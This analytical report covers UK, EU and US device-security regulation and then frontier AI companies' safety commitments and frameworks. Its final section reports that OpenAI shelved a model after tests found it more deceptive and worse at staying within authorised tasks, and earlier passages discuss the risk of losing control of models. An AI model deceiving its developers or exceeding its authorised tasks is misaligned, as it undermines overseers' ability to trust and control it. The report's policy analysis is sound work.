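Many connected devices used to ship with the same username and password on every unit, often "admin" for both. Manufacturers expected buyers to change them, but many buyers never did, and on some devices they could not. Anyone who knew the factory login could then take control of the device over the internet.

In 2016 attackers exploited this weakness with Mirai, a malicious program that searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders and tried a short list of factory logins on each. The attackers then used the captured devices to flood their targets with traffic. That October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. Much of the harm fell on strangers, and the owner of a captured camera usually noticed nothing, so owners had little reason to pay more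 for a secure one.

### From the Code to a European standard

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a draft code in March 2018. David Rogers, a mobile phone security specialist, wrote the draft with the department, as he recounts in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018). The privacy regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, commented on it. SAFECode, a software industry body, contributed its guidance on secure development, according to Lipner's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*.

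The UK government published the final version, the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), that October. (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects that connect to a network.) Most of the guidelines describe a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The government listed passwords, reports of security flaws and software updates first because it expected action on these to bring the largest short-term benefits.

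In February 2019 the European standards body ETSI published TS 103 645, a technical specification based on the Code. With substantial help from the British government, ETSI developed it into a full European standard, EN 303 645, published in June 2020. The standard covers the same subjects as the Code but divides them into numbered provisions, some required and others recommended. The guideline on software updates alone became more than a dozen provisions. ETSI has also published a method that outside laboratories can use to check whether a device conforms to the standard.

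### Why the government gave up on voluntary uptake

Several companies and experts who commented on the draft asked how the UK government would get industry to adopt the Code, according to its *Government response to the Secure by Design informal consultation*. The government proposed a law in May 2019, less than seven months after publishing the final Code, and announced in January 2020 that it would legislate.

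DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) states that, of 331 manufacturers supplying the British market, more than 90% had no adequate system for receiving reports of security flaws. But this figure comes from a 2018 review, and the final Code came out only in October of that year. It shows how poor practice was when the Code arrived, but is little evidence of whether companies would have adopted the Code in time.

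Later, more useful evidence comes from a yearly survey published by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. Rogers's company, Copper Horse, conducts the survey by listing the best-selling connected products at large retailers around the world and checking whether each manufacturer gives security researchers a way to report a flaw. Rogers is therefore helping to measure the uptake of a code he drafted, but the data are public and anyone can check whether a manufacturer's disclosure policy is online. The figures below come from the eighth edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

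| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | British law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Code published in October |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Consultation on a law in May |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Law announced in January |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Detailed plans published in April |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Detailed regulations made in September |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Duties took effect on 29 April |
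| 2025 | 40.5% | Duties in force all year |

Under the Code alone, the share rose by less than four percentage points in a year. A company can meet this guideline by publishing a contact address and answering messages, so the slow progress supports the government's decision. In April 2021 a minister told the UK Parliament that poor security practices remained "commonplace" despite the Code and the new industry standards.

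### How much the law changed

Part of the jump in 2024 was a recovery from the year before, when the researchers had added many manufacturers to the sample and the share fell, so the law can't explain all of it. Between 2022 and 2025 the share rose by about 4.5 points a year, almost exactly the same pace as in the previous four years. Panesar and colleagues had expected regulation to speed up adoption and call the lack of acceleration "concerning".

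Since 2020 the researchers have also counted the manufacturers that tell people when to expect a response, a narrower measure that fits the British law better because the law now requires this information. The share of manufacturers that provide it more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and their number then rose from 97 to 136 in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the British law by name.

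The survey includes manufacturers that may not sell in Britain, so the researchers also check popular brands at particular retailers. At six British retailers, the manufacturer had a reporting policy in 70 of 81 cases (86%) in 2025, up from 73% a year earlier. The share was 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, and 60% at Amazon's British site.

American retailers improved faster, from 45% to 78%, although no federal law imposed the same duties. But the comparison is unreliable because in 2025 the researchers began counting at most 15 manufacturers per shop. At Walmart this cut the list from 29 manufacturers to 15 and probably removed obscure brands. The British lists were already that short, so the British increase is better evidence.

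Business customers seem to have achieved more without a law. Of the 48 makers of connected devices for companies in the survey, 44 have a reporting policy. A company's security staff can ask about such a policy before they buy, whereas somebody choosing a baby monitor is unlikely to know that such policies exist.

### What became law

The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* gave ministers the power to set security requirements. They did so in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024.

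| Guideline in the 2018 Code | Duty under the 2023 regulations |
|---|---|
| 1. No default passwords | Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user |
| 2. Publish a contact for reports of security flaws, and act on them in good time | Publish a contact, and state when people who report a flaw will hear back |
| 3. Keep software updated, and publish how long updates will last and why | Publish how long updates will last |
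| 4. Store passwords and keys securely | None beyond the password rule |
| 5. Encrypt sensitive data in transit | None |
| 6. Close unused connections and limit access | None |
| 7. Check that nobody has altered the software | None |
| 8. Protect personal data | None, but data-protection law already applied |
| 9. Keep devices working through outages | None |
| 10. Monitor any usage data for signs of attack | None |
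| 11. Make it easy to delete personal data | None |
| 12. Make secure installation easy | None |
| 13. Check the data that a device receives | None |

The password duty is the strongest of the three, and more precise than the guideline. A manufacturer can't give its devices passwords that follow a sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. The *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product cyber* (2021) explains that ministers also wanted to cover passwords hidden inside components, where the owner can't normally reach them. Mirai had exploited such passwords.

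The other two duties mainly require manufacturers to publish information. A company must state when it will acknowledge a report of a security flaw and when it will send progress updates, but the regulations set no deadline for fixing the flaw. The Code asked companies to act "in a timely manner" and gave 90 days as the usual limit.

The duty on updates sets no minimum length of support. A manufacturer that clearly promised one month of security updates would comply. It may extend the period later but not shorten it, and if it sells the product on its own website, it must display the period as prominently as the main product details. Publishing the period may help buyers compare products, and some manufacturers may offer longer support as a result. But the duty doesn't apply to a device that cannot receive updates. Under the Code, the owner of such a device should at least be able to disconnect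 it from the network and replace it.

Manufacturers judge their own compliance and declare it in a statement that accompanies the product. They can comply by following EN 303 645, but need to meet only the provisions that match the three duties, at most four in all. The regulations still cite the June 2020 edition of the standard, although ETSI has since revised it. They exempt several types of product, including laptops, desktop computers, and the medical devices and electric-car chargers that separate rules cover.

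### Why ministers started with three

The government considered making all thirteen guidelines compulsory, but argued in DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019) that this would burden manufacturers, especially small ones, and could discourage innovation. It also argued that a short list would take effect sooner and still guard against attacks like Mirai, and that the three duties were easier to enforce because it was clear whether a product met them.

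Many of those who replied agreed, but several wanted all thirteen guidelines, or at least more than three. One warned of "a race to the bottom where only those top three requirements are pursued". Others wanted independent checks on products before they went on sale. The government kept to the three and let manufacturers assess their own products. In 2021 it said it would give itself the power to require independent assessment of riskier products, but did not intend to use it at first.

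The argument about testing was stronger in 2019 than it is now. An inspector can easily check whether a company has published a contact address, but the sixth guideline, "minimise exposed attack surfaces", is open to interpretation. ETSI's assessment method has since removed much of that difficulty. The argument about cost still applies to small firms, but it can't explain why the government left out a minimum support period, which it could have set low at first and raised later.

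Nobody has measured whether the feared race to the bottom happened. The yearly survey covers reporting policies because outsiders can see them, whereas checking encryption or secure storage means testing the device. The survey does contain signs of minimal compliance. Some companies that adopted a policy because of the law put it among their legal notices, where a security researcher may not look. The kitchen brand Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, answered 11% of reports within the times recommended by the company that hosts its reporting system.

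### Enforcement and plans for more duties

The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the regulations. It can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum fine for a single breach is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Compliance & Risks' *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (2022) and Regulations (2023)*. In the UK government's *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, the regulator promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is.

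More than a year after the duties took effect, the shop survey found no reporting policy in 11 of its 81 British cases, six of them on Amazon. Unless those products were exempt, their manufacturers were probably breaking the law. A regulator could repeat this check in a few days by visiting the manufacturers' websites.

Ministers presented the three duties as a beginning. In 2019 the government said it would add further guidelines "in small steps", and in 2021 it listed eight areas where it might do so, including software updates and the protection of stored data. It has not yet added any. The government amended the regulations twice in 2025, to exempt most motor vehicles and to accept certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels in place of the manufacturer's statement of compliance. The first official review is not due until April 2029, although the government had promised to review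 the Code at least every two years.

A broader change is possible. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and the government has not said which department will run the consultation.

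### Whether the Code raised or limited the legal minimum

The Code helped to raise the legal minimum. Earlier product laws set no basic level of cyber security for these devices, and all three duties come from the Code. The Code also led to an international standard, which made legislation easier. In 2021 the government said it was time to enforce such standards because they were now in place internationally. Australia has since adopted duties that match the British ones, for products made from March 2026.

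The evidence that the Code also limited the law is weaker. The Code ranked its guidelines to show companies where to start, and the government then used the same ranking to decide which ones to make law. With a "top three" already agreed, ministers could regulate quickly without reopening the argument over the other ten. But they rejected the full list because of its cost to industry, an objection they would have faced anyway. Without the Code, they might have banned only default passwords.

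The Code is harder to blame for the lack of progress since 2024, because it recommends most of what the law leaves out. The EU has since used device standards to support broader legal duties. British ministers can go further through regulations that Parliament approves, without a committee's vote or a new Act. They could begin by requiring a minimum support period, since manufacturers already have to publish their support periods, which ministers could use to judge what is feasible.

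## Device security in the EU and the US: standards, rules and labels

The European Union could draw on the same voluntary standard as Britain, EN 303 645, but its law goes much further. Its radio equipment rules have set security requirements for internet-connected products since August 2025, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will impose a longer list on most connected hardware and software. The United States has no comparable federal law, but in 2023 it announced a voluntary security label, which is not yet on products in shops.

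### Why the EU ordered a new standard

The Radio Equipment Directive governs products that send or receive radio signals, including anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. In 2022 the European Commission activated three security requirements in the directive. Internet-connected products must not harm networks and must protect personal data, and those that handle money must also guard against fraud. The rules cover household devices and laptops, which British law exempts.

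The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write new harmonised standards to support these rules. It did not ask ETSI, which wrote EN 303 645, probably because that standard fitted the rules poorly. EN 303 645 is for consumer devices, while the rules also cover office equipment, and it has no section on payments. Many of its provisions are recommendations, and others set a goal without defining when a product has met it. That makes it a weak basis for a presumption of conformity, which depends on showing that a product meets the standard.

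CEN and CENELEC produced the EN 18031 series, with one part for each legal requirement. For each safeguard, such as access control or secure updates, the manufacturer follows a decision tree to work out whether the product needs it and whether the chosen method is adequate. The result is pass, fail or not applicable.

The working group had 208 members. It needed 24 months instead of its initial 14, according to Amirifar (2025), in *CEN & CENELEC Report to EC EG RE#21*. The Commission postponed the rules from August 2024 to August 2025 to allow more time for the standards. A committee that drafts slowly can delay a law without opposing it, and the pre-emption model leaves out this kind of influence.

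### The Commission's restrictions

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three parts of EN 18031 but withheld the presumption of conformity from several options in them. One of these options let manufacturers give users the choice of having no password. The standards bodies had approved this text eight years after the Mirai attacks, but the European Commission concluded that products using the option would not properly address the risk of unauthorised access.

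| What EN 18031 allowed | Products affected | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Users may go without a password | All products with this option | Require a password and self-assess, or use an outside assessor |
| Access controls may leave out parents and guardians | Toys and childcare devices | Add parental control and self-assess, or use an outside assessor |
| One of several methods is enough to secure updates | Equipment that handles money | Use an outside assessor, whatever the design |

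The Commission also stated that the "rationale" and "guidance" sections, which contain explanations and examples, carry no presumption of conformity.

A manufacturer that fully applies a cited standard may assess its own product. If it relies on a restricted option, it must have the product assessed by a notified body, an assessor that a national government has approved. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*, 24 notified bodies were competent to do this work.

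A restriction therefore removes the cheaper route to compliance without banning the product. Granite River Labs (2025), a commercial test laboratory, gives the example of a smart display that lets users skip the password. Its maker can still try to convince a notified body that the display is secure by other means.

Amirifar reports that at a meeting in February 2025 the Commission told the experts that it did not want an amendment and expected no further work to remove the restrictions. The weak password clause therefore remains in the published standard, though it gives no legal advantage in the EU. A foreign regulator that copied EN 18031 without the Commission's notices would copy the weak clause too.

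### What the delay cost manufacturers

Before the decision, companies did not know which standard they would have to meet. Ezurio, which makes wireless modules, told customers in *When will EN 18031-1, -2, and -3 be accepted in the OJ* that official assessments had been negative and that no date was available. Ezurio expected the Commission to insist on changes before citing the series, but the Commission cited the existing text with restrictions, six months before the rules applied. A company that had designed its product around an optional password had those six months to change the design or find an assessor.

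The complaint about cost is strongest for payment equipment, because it needed an outside assessment however it was designed. Most other manufacturers could avoid that expense by requiring a password or adding parental controls.

The standards also contain errors because they were written in haste. One requirement in the part on money protects "privacy assets" where the drafters meant financial assets. The working group wanted to correct such errors, but Amirifar notes that even this correction might count as a technical change.

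Without any cited standard, every manufacturer would have needed a notified body, and two dozen assessors would have struggled to handle the whole market. That puts a regulator under pressure to accept a flawed standard as the deadline approaches. The Commission could reject the weak parts by restricting particular clauses and still let most companies assess themselves.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

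The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024. Its essential requirements, the results that manufacturers must achieve, include most of what the British Code recommended but British law left out. Manufacturers must protect stored and transmitted data, limit the ways an attacker could get into a product, keep its essential functions available after an attack, and let users permanently delete their data. The Act also goes beyond the Code on several points.

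| Subject | British Code of 2018 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length of support | Publish how long updates will last, and why | At least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter |
| Security updates | Provide them in good time | Provide them free and without delay, with automatic installation by default where applicable |
| Flaws known before sale | No explicit requirement | Do not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit |
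| Software components | Not covered | Keep a list of them |
| Flaws that attackers are using | No duty to tell the authorities | Warn the authorities within 24 hours |
| Independent assessment | None | Compulsory for some riskier products, and for others that lack a suitable standard |

The minimum support period makes the largest practical difference, because British law sets none. A door lock that people are expected to use for ten years should get more than the usual five years of support.

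Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using. This includes flaws in products sold before the Act's main duties begin. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) lists the steps for reporting a flaw as a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Doc McConnell of Finite State, which sells compliance help, said many firms lack an accurate inventory of the software in their products. They may therefore struggle to identify the affected products within hours.

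The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They are broad, so the standards have a lot of influence over how secure products are in practice. For example, the duty to limit the ways into a product could mean closing every unused connection or only the most obvious ones. Each manufacturer must decide based on its own risk assessment, and a harmonised standard can make that decision more or less demanding.

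Most of those standards are late or unfinished. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first on 19 November 2026, when more than 30 were in preparation. That standard sets out general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, and later ones will cover particular products. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* reported that ETSI expected to finish its 17 product standards by December 2026.

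A standard gives manufacturers no legal advantage until the European Commission cites it, and by 30 July 2026 the Commission had cited none for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The Commission had proposed giving the drafters two more months for the standards due in 2026. One of the general parts was not due until autumn 2027, only weeks before manufacturers must comply.

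The delay matters most for what the Act calls "important" products, which include baby monitors, security cameras, smart locks and routers. Makers of most of these products may assess themselves only if they apply a cited standard or one of two official substitutes, such as specifications written by the Commission. Otherwise they must pay for an outside assessment. Small firms may struggle to pay the fees, and firms of any size risk having to wait for an assessment.

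This rule gives industry a reason to write an acceptable standard. American table-saw makers could avoid regulation by having an adequate voluntary standard, but under the Cyber Resilience Act the legal duties apply whether or not the committee finishes, and manufacturers face more outside scrutiny if the standard is missing or rejected. If a standards body misses its deadline or delivers something inadequate, the Commission can also write common specifications itself.

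The EU's experience is evidence against blaming the British Code for Britain's narrow law. The EU started from the same voluntary texts, set compulsory requirements on most of the subjects they covered, and added new duties. Britain and the EU had different politics and markets, but the Code's ranking of its guidelines did not prevent EU legislators from demanding more.

### The American baseline and California's law

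The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate manufacturers, published a security baseline for consumer devices in 2022. A presidential order had asked it to develop criteria for a security label. The baseline has ten parts. Six concern the product, which should:

- have a unique identity
- let authorised users change its settings
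- protect data
- restrict access
- accept secure updates
- record information that helps detect an attack

The other four cover the manufacturer's work, such as documenting the product's security, receiving reports of flaws and telling customers about them. NIST describes outcomes, leaves the tests to others and sets no minimum support period.

California had already passed a law in 2018, which took effect in January 2020. It requires manufacturers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features suited to what the device does and the information it handles. If people can log into a device from outside the local network, a reasonable feature can be either a password unique to each unit or a requirement that the owner create new login details before first use. Only public officials, such as the state attorney general, can enforce the law.

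A reasonableness test can become stricter as practice improves, without a new statute. The password provision partly undermines this, because a manufacturer can argue that a unique password was enough. In 2022 California added another way to comply, for devices that carry a label conforming to NIST's criteria and have passed a third-party assessment.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio equipment, based its label, the Cyber Trust Mark, on the NIST baseline. The label is for wireless consumer products and carries a code that shoppers can scan to learn how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set up the device safely. Companies called label administrators will approve products after laboratory tests. A lead administrator recommends the detailed standards and tests, and the FCC decides whether to approve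 them (Covington, *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator*, 2026).

The FCC adopted the framework in March 2024 and chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, as lead administrator that December. UL submitted its recommendations in June 2025. That month the FCC paused the programme because of UL's test sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reported. UL withdrew in December 2025.

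In April 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named a non-profit certification body as the replacement. The government does not fund its work, so the administrators must share the costs.

According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026), no administrator can approve products until it is accredited for the Cyber Trust Mark programme. The required security controls and tests are also unsettled. In October, DiMolfetta's *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (2026) reported that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year. More than three years after the programme was announced, there is still no uptake to measure.

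Even a working label may attract few companies. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, by the law firm Wiley, warns that displaying the label amounts to a public claim about security, which customers could use in court after a breach. The FCC declined to protect participants from such lawsuits or to override state law. Makers of driverless cars face a similar risk if they publicly commit to a safety standard. California's treatment of approved labels gives companies some legal benefit, but only in that state.

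### Who can reject a weak clause

In the EU, the Commission can reject a clause before it gives any manufacturer a legal advantage, and the committee that wrote the clause cannot outvote the Commission. National governments can object later. France objected to EN 50566, a standard on human exposure to radio waves from handheld devices, and CENELEC drafted an amendment in response. The first version of the amendment was delayed because an official assessment found that it did not comply with the directive. In June 2025 CENELEC expected to publish the amendment that autumn, eight years after the standard's date. Correcting a clause after citation can evidently take much longer than restricting it at the start.

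The FCC has a similar power over its label and seems willing to use it. A stakeholder committee recommended that manufacturers renew their certification every five years, arguing that a shorter period would burden them. In October 2026 the responsible FCC bureau said it preferred three years, because a five-year period risked "leaving consumers with outdated cybersecurity protections", as quoted in *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). At each renewal, manufacturers would have to meet any requirements added since the last one, so a shorter period would bring improvements to products sooner. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and products marketed to children. It is taking comments until 23 December and may still change its position.

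The FCC's requirements apply only to companies that want its label. A manufacturer that dislikes a strict clause can sell the same product without the label, whereas in the EU it would have to satisfy an outside assessor. California's officials can act against a manufacturer that never applied for a label, but only once the device is on sale, and they must persuade a court that the device's security was unreasonable. If the FCC approved a weak requirement, California's officials might lose that option for labelled devices, because the state could treat the label as proof of compliance.

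## Frontier AI commitments from 2023 to 2026: what companies promised and what they did

The carmakers' braking pledge of 2016 named a test, a share of vehicles and a date, so anyone could check whether the companies had kept it. Since 2023, AI companies have made less specific promises to governments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These promises range from testing for dangerous abilities to hiring outside auditors. The companies have kept some, neglected others and rewritten the most demanding ones.

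### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two of the commitments dealt with safety before release. Companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. Two more covered security. Companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four concerned public trust. They included promises to mark AI-generated sound and images and to publish each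 model's abilities and limits.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company behind the leader could therefore launch a new model that none of the promises covered. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed part of this gap. Companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments remained in place after the next administration rescinded its predecessor's executive order on AI, but that nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

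In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. This was stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company set its own thresholds.

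### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out what a company's staff should test for and what they should do about the results. It might set a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Staff then test each new model for signs of that ability, for example by comparing how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter limits on who can copy the model's weights.

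Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and borrowed the idea of numbered levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed that December with a draft Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. All three already had frameworks when they promised at Seoul to write them. The commitments mattered more for spreading the practice to other companies, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts. Some laws now require such frameworks.

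By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, which it published that August.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues were the first to thoroughly check whether companies had kept their 2023 promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the question asked.

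The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed almost automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
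| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute access to their models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned full marks |

Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

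Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. One of the 30 points depended largely on membership itself, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than those who joined in September, at 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the July signatories' business. If so, some of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done anyway, a difficulty that studies of Responsible Care also faced.

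The scores are also less exact than they look. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of them, but random guessing would produce agreement about half the time, since the questions were yes-or-no and about half the points were awarded. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. One question was whether the company took steps to protect children. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

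### What published documents can and cannot prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so privately. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reason to keep some methods secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for protecting model weights, so the other companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

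A point awarded for a published statement is also weak evidence of what a company did. A company may report that outsiders red-teamed a model without disclosing how many hours they had, which version they tested or which problems it left unfixed. The British survey of connected devices was more reliable in this respect because publishing a contact for security reports was itself the duty, whereas what an AI company publishes is often only indirect evidence of the practice that matters.

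Low scores can still be useful because they show where a promise is too vague to check and give companies a reason to publish more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state their goal, specify what evidence would prove completion, and require a public report, for example after six months. They also recommend different commitments for different kinds of company, because several signatories mostly did not develop models and had few model weights to protect.

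Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older hazardous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so a standards committee could demand far more than the typical framework offers using only practices already in the frameworks. Most of the companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development. The ratings cover only what companies wrote, so a firm with careful staff but a modest framework would score badly.

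The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, assesses companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. In December 2025, its expert panel gave none of the eight companies an overall grade above C+, and none got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute's position probably affects which questions it asks, but its ranking was similar to the one in the White House study, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on top.

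Even a promise to publish can lead to a dispute over whether a company has kept it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the first release experimental, said it was honouring them. Nobody could settle the dispute because the commitments did not define which releases counted.

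### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks, and they have moved in both directions.

| Company | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026: regular public risk reports, with outside review of some of them | May 2025: security standard no longer covers some insiders. February 2026: no general promise to pause |
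| OpenAI | April 2025: separate category for AI that improves AI, and research on models that hide their abilities | April 2025: persuasion removed from the risks with thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: recommended security levels for each threshold. September 2025: a threshold for harmful manipulation, and safety reviews for some models used only inside the company | February 2025: adoption of the framework may depend on what other companies do |

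Within six months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about similar persuasion risks. OpenAI dropped its separate threshold for persuasion, explaining that its usage rules and its work against influence campaigns would handle the risk. Google DeepMind then added a threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations. A consensus standard would have forced the two companies to debate the question in one committee. Separate frameworks let each company try its own approach, but they also let a company drop a risk category without having to convince anyone outside it.

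Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025, days before it first applied its stricter safeguards to a model, it narrowed the security standard for those safeguards. They no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who already had, or could request, access to systems that handle model weights. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a much more limited promise to consider delaying development if it was both leading the field and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant.

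Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable government hackers. Governments had not passed the laws it had hoped for.

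These are serious reasons. But the 2023 promise was valuable because it would apply when pausing was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. Anyone who had treated it as a substitute for law would have overvalued it.

The new policy did make Anthropic easier to check. Under the old one, outsiders mostly had to trust the company's judgement that a model was below a threshold. The risk reports set out the evidence for that judgement, and outside reviewers can publicly disagree with it.

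### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all given themselves some room to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar clause, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. Google DeepMind's version is broader because it can apply even if no rival has released a dangerous system. The company describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

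The usual defence of these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once a careless rival has released an equally dangerous model. This is a good argument about some kinds of misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use the model without filters, so a second unfiltered model adds little danger.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model or its developer. Suppose every company that trains a certain kind of model without good safeguards has a 2% chance of losing control of it, with disastrous results. If one company does this, the risk is 2%. If a second does the same and the two risks are independent, the total is

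1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

The second company has doubled the danger, however reckless the first one was, so a clause that treats both cases alike can excuse too much. A better clause would let a company relax its filters against misuse after a rival's release, but not its protections against losing control of its own systems.

Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has triggered the clause. If one company relaxes its commitments, the next could use that as a reason to relax its own, and the most careless developer would then influence safety at every company. Industries with binding rules avoid this problem because the rules apply to every firm at once. That is one reason a careful AI company might want regulation, apart from any wish to raise its competitors' costs.

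### Evidence from 2026 on whether the promises bind

In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or how far a model does what its developers intend. The model was reportedly more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorised tasks.

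This is good evidence that a company's own safety standard can stop a launch, even when a competitor could use those weeks to win customers. But OpenAI had other reasons to hold back a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions. Business customers would not want one, and the company was under pressure over earlier incidents. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and a delay of a month or two does not show what the company would do if a safety problem took two years to fix.

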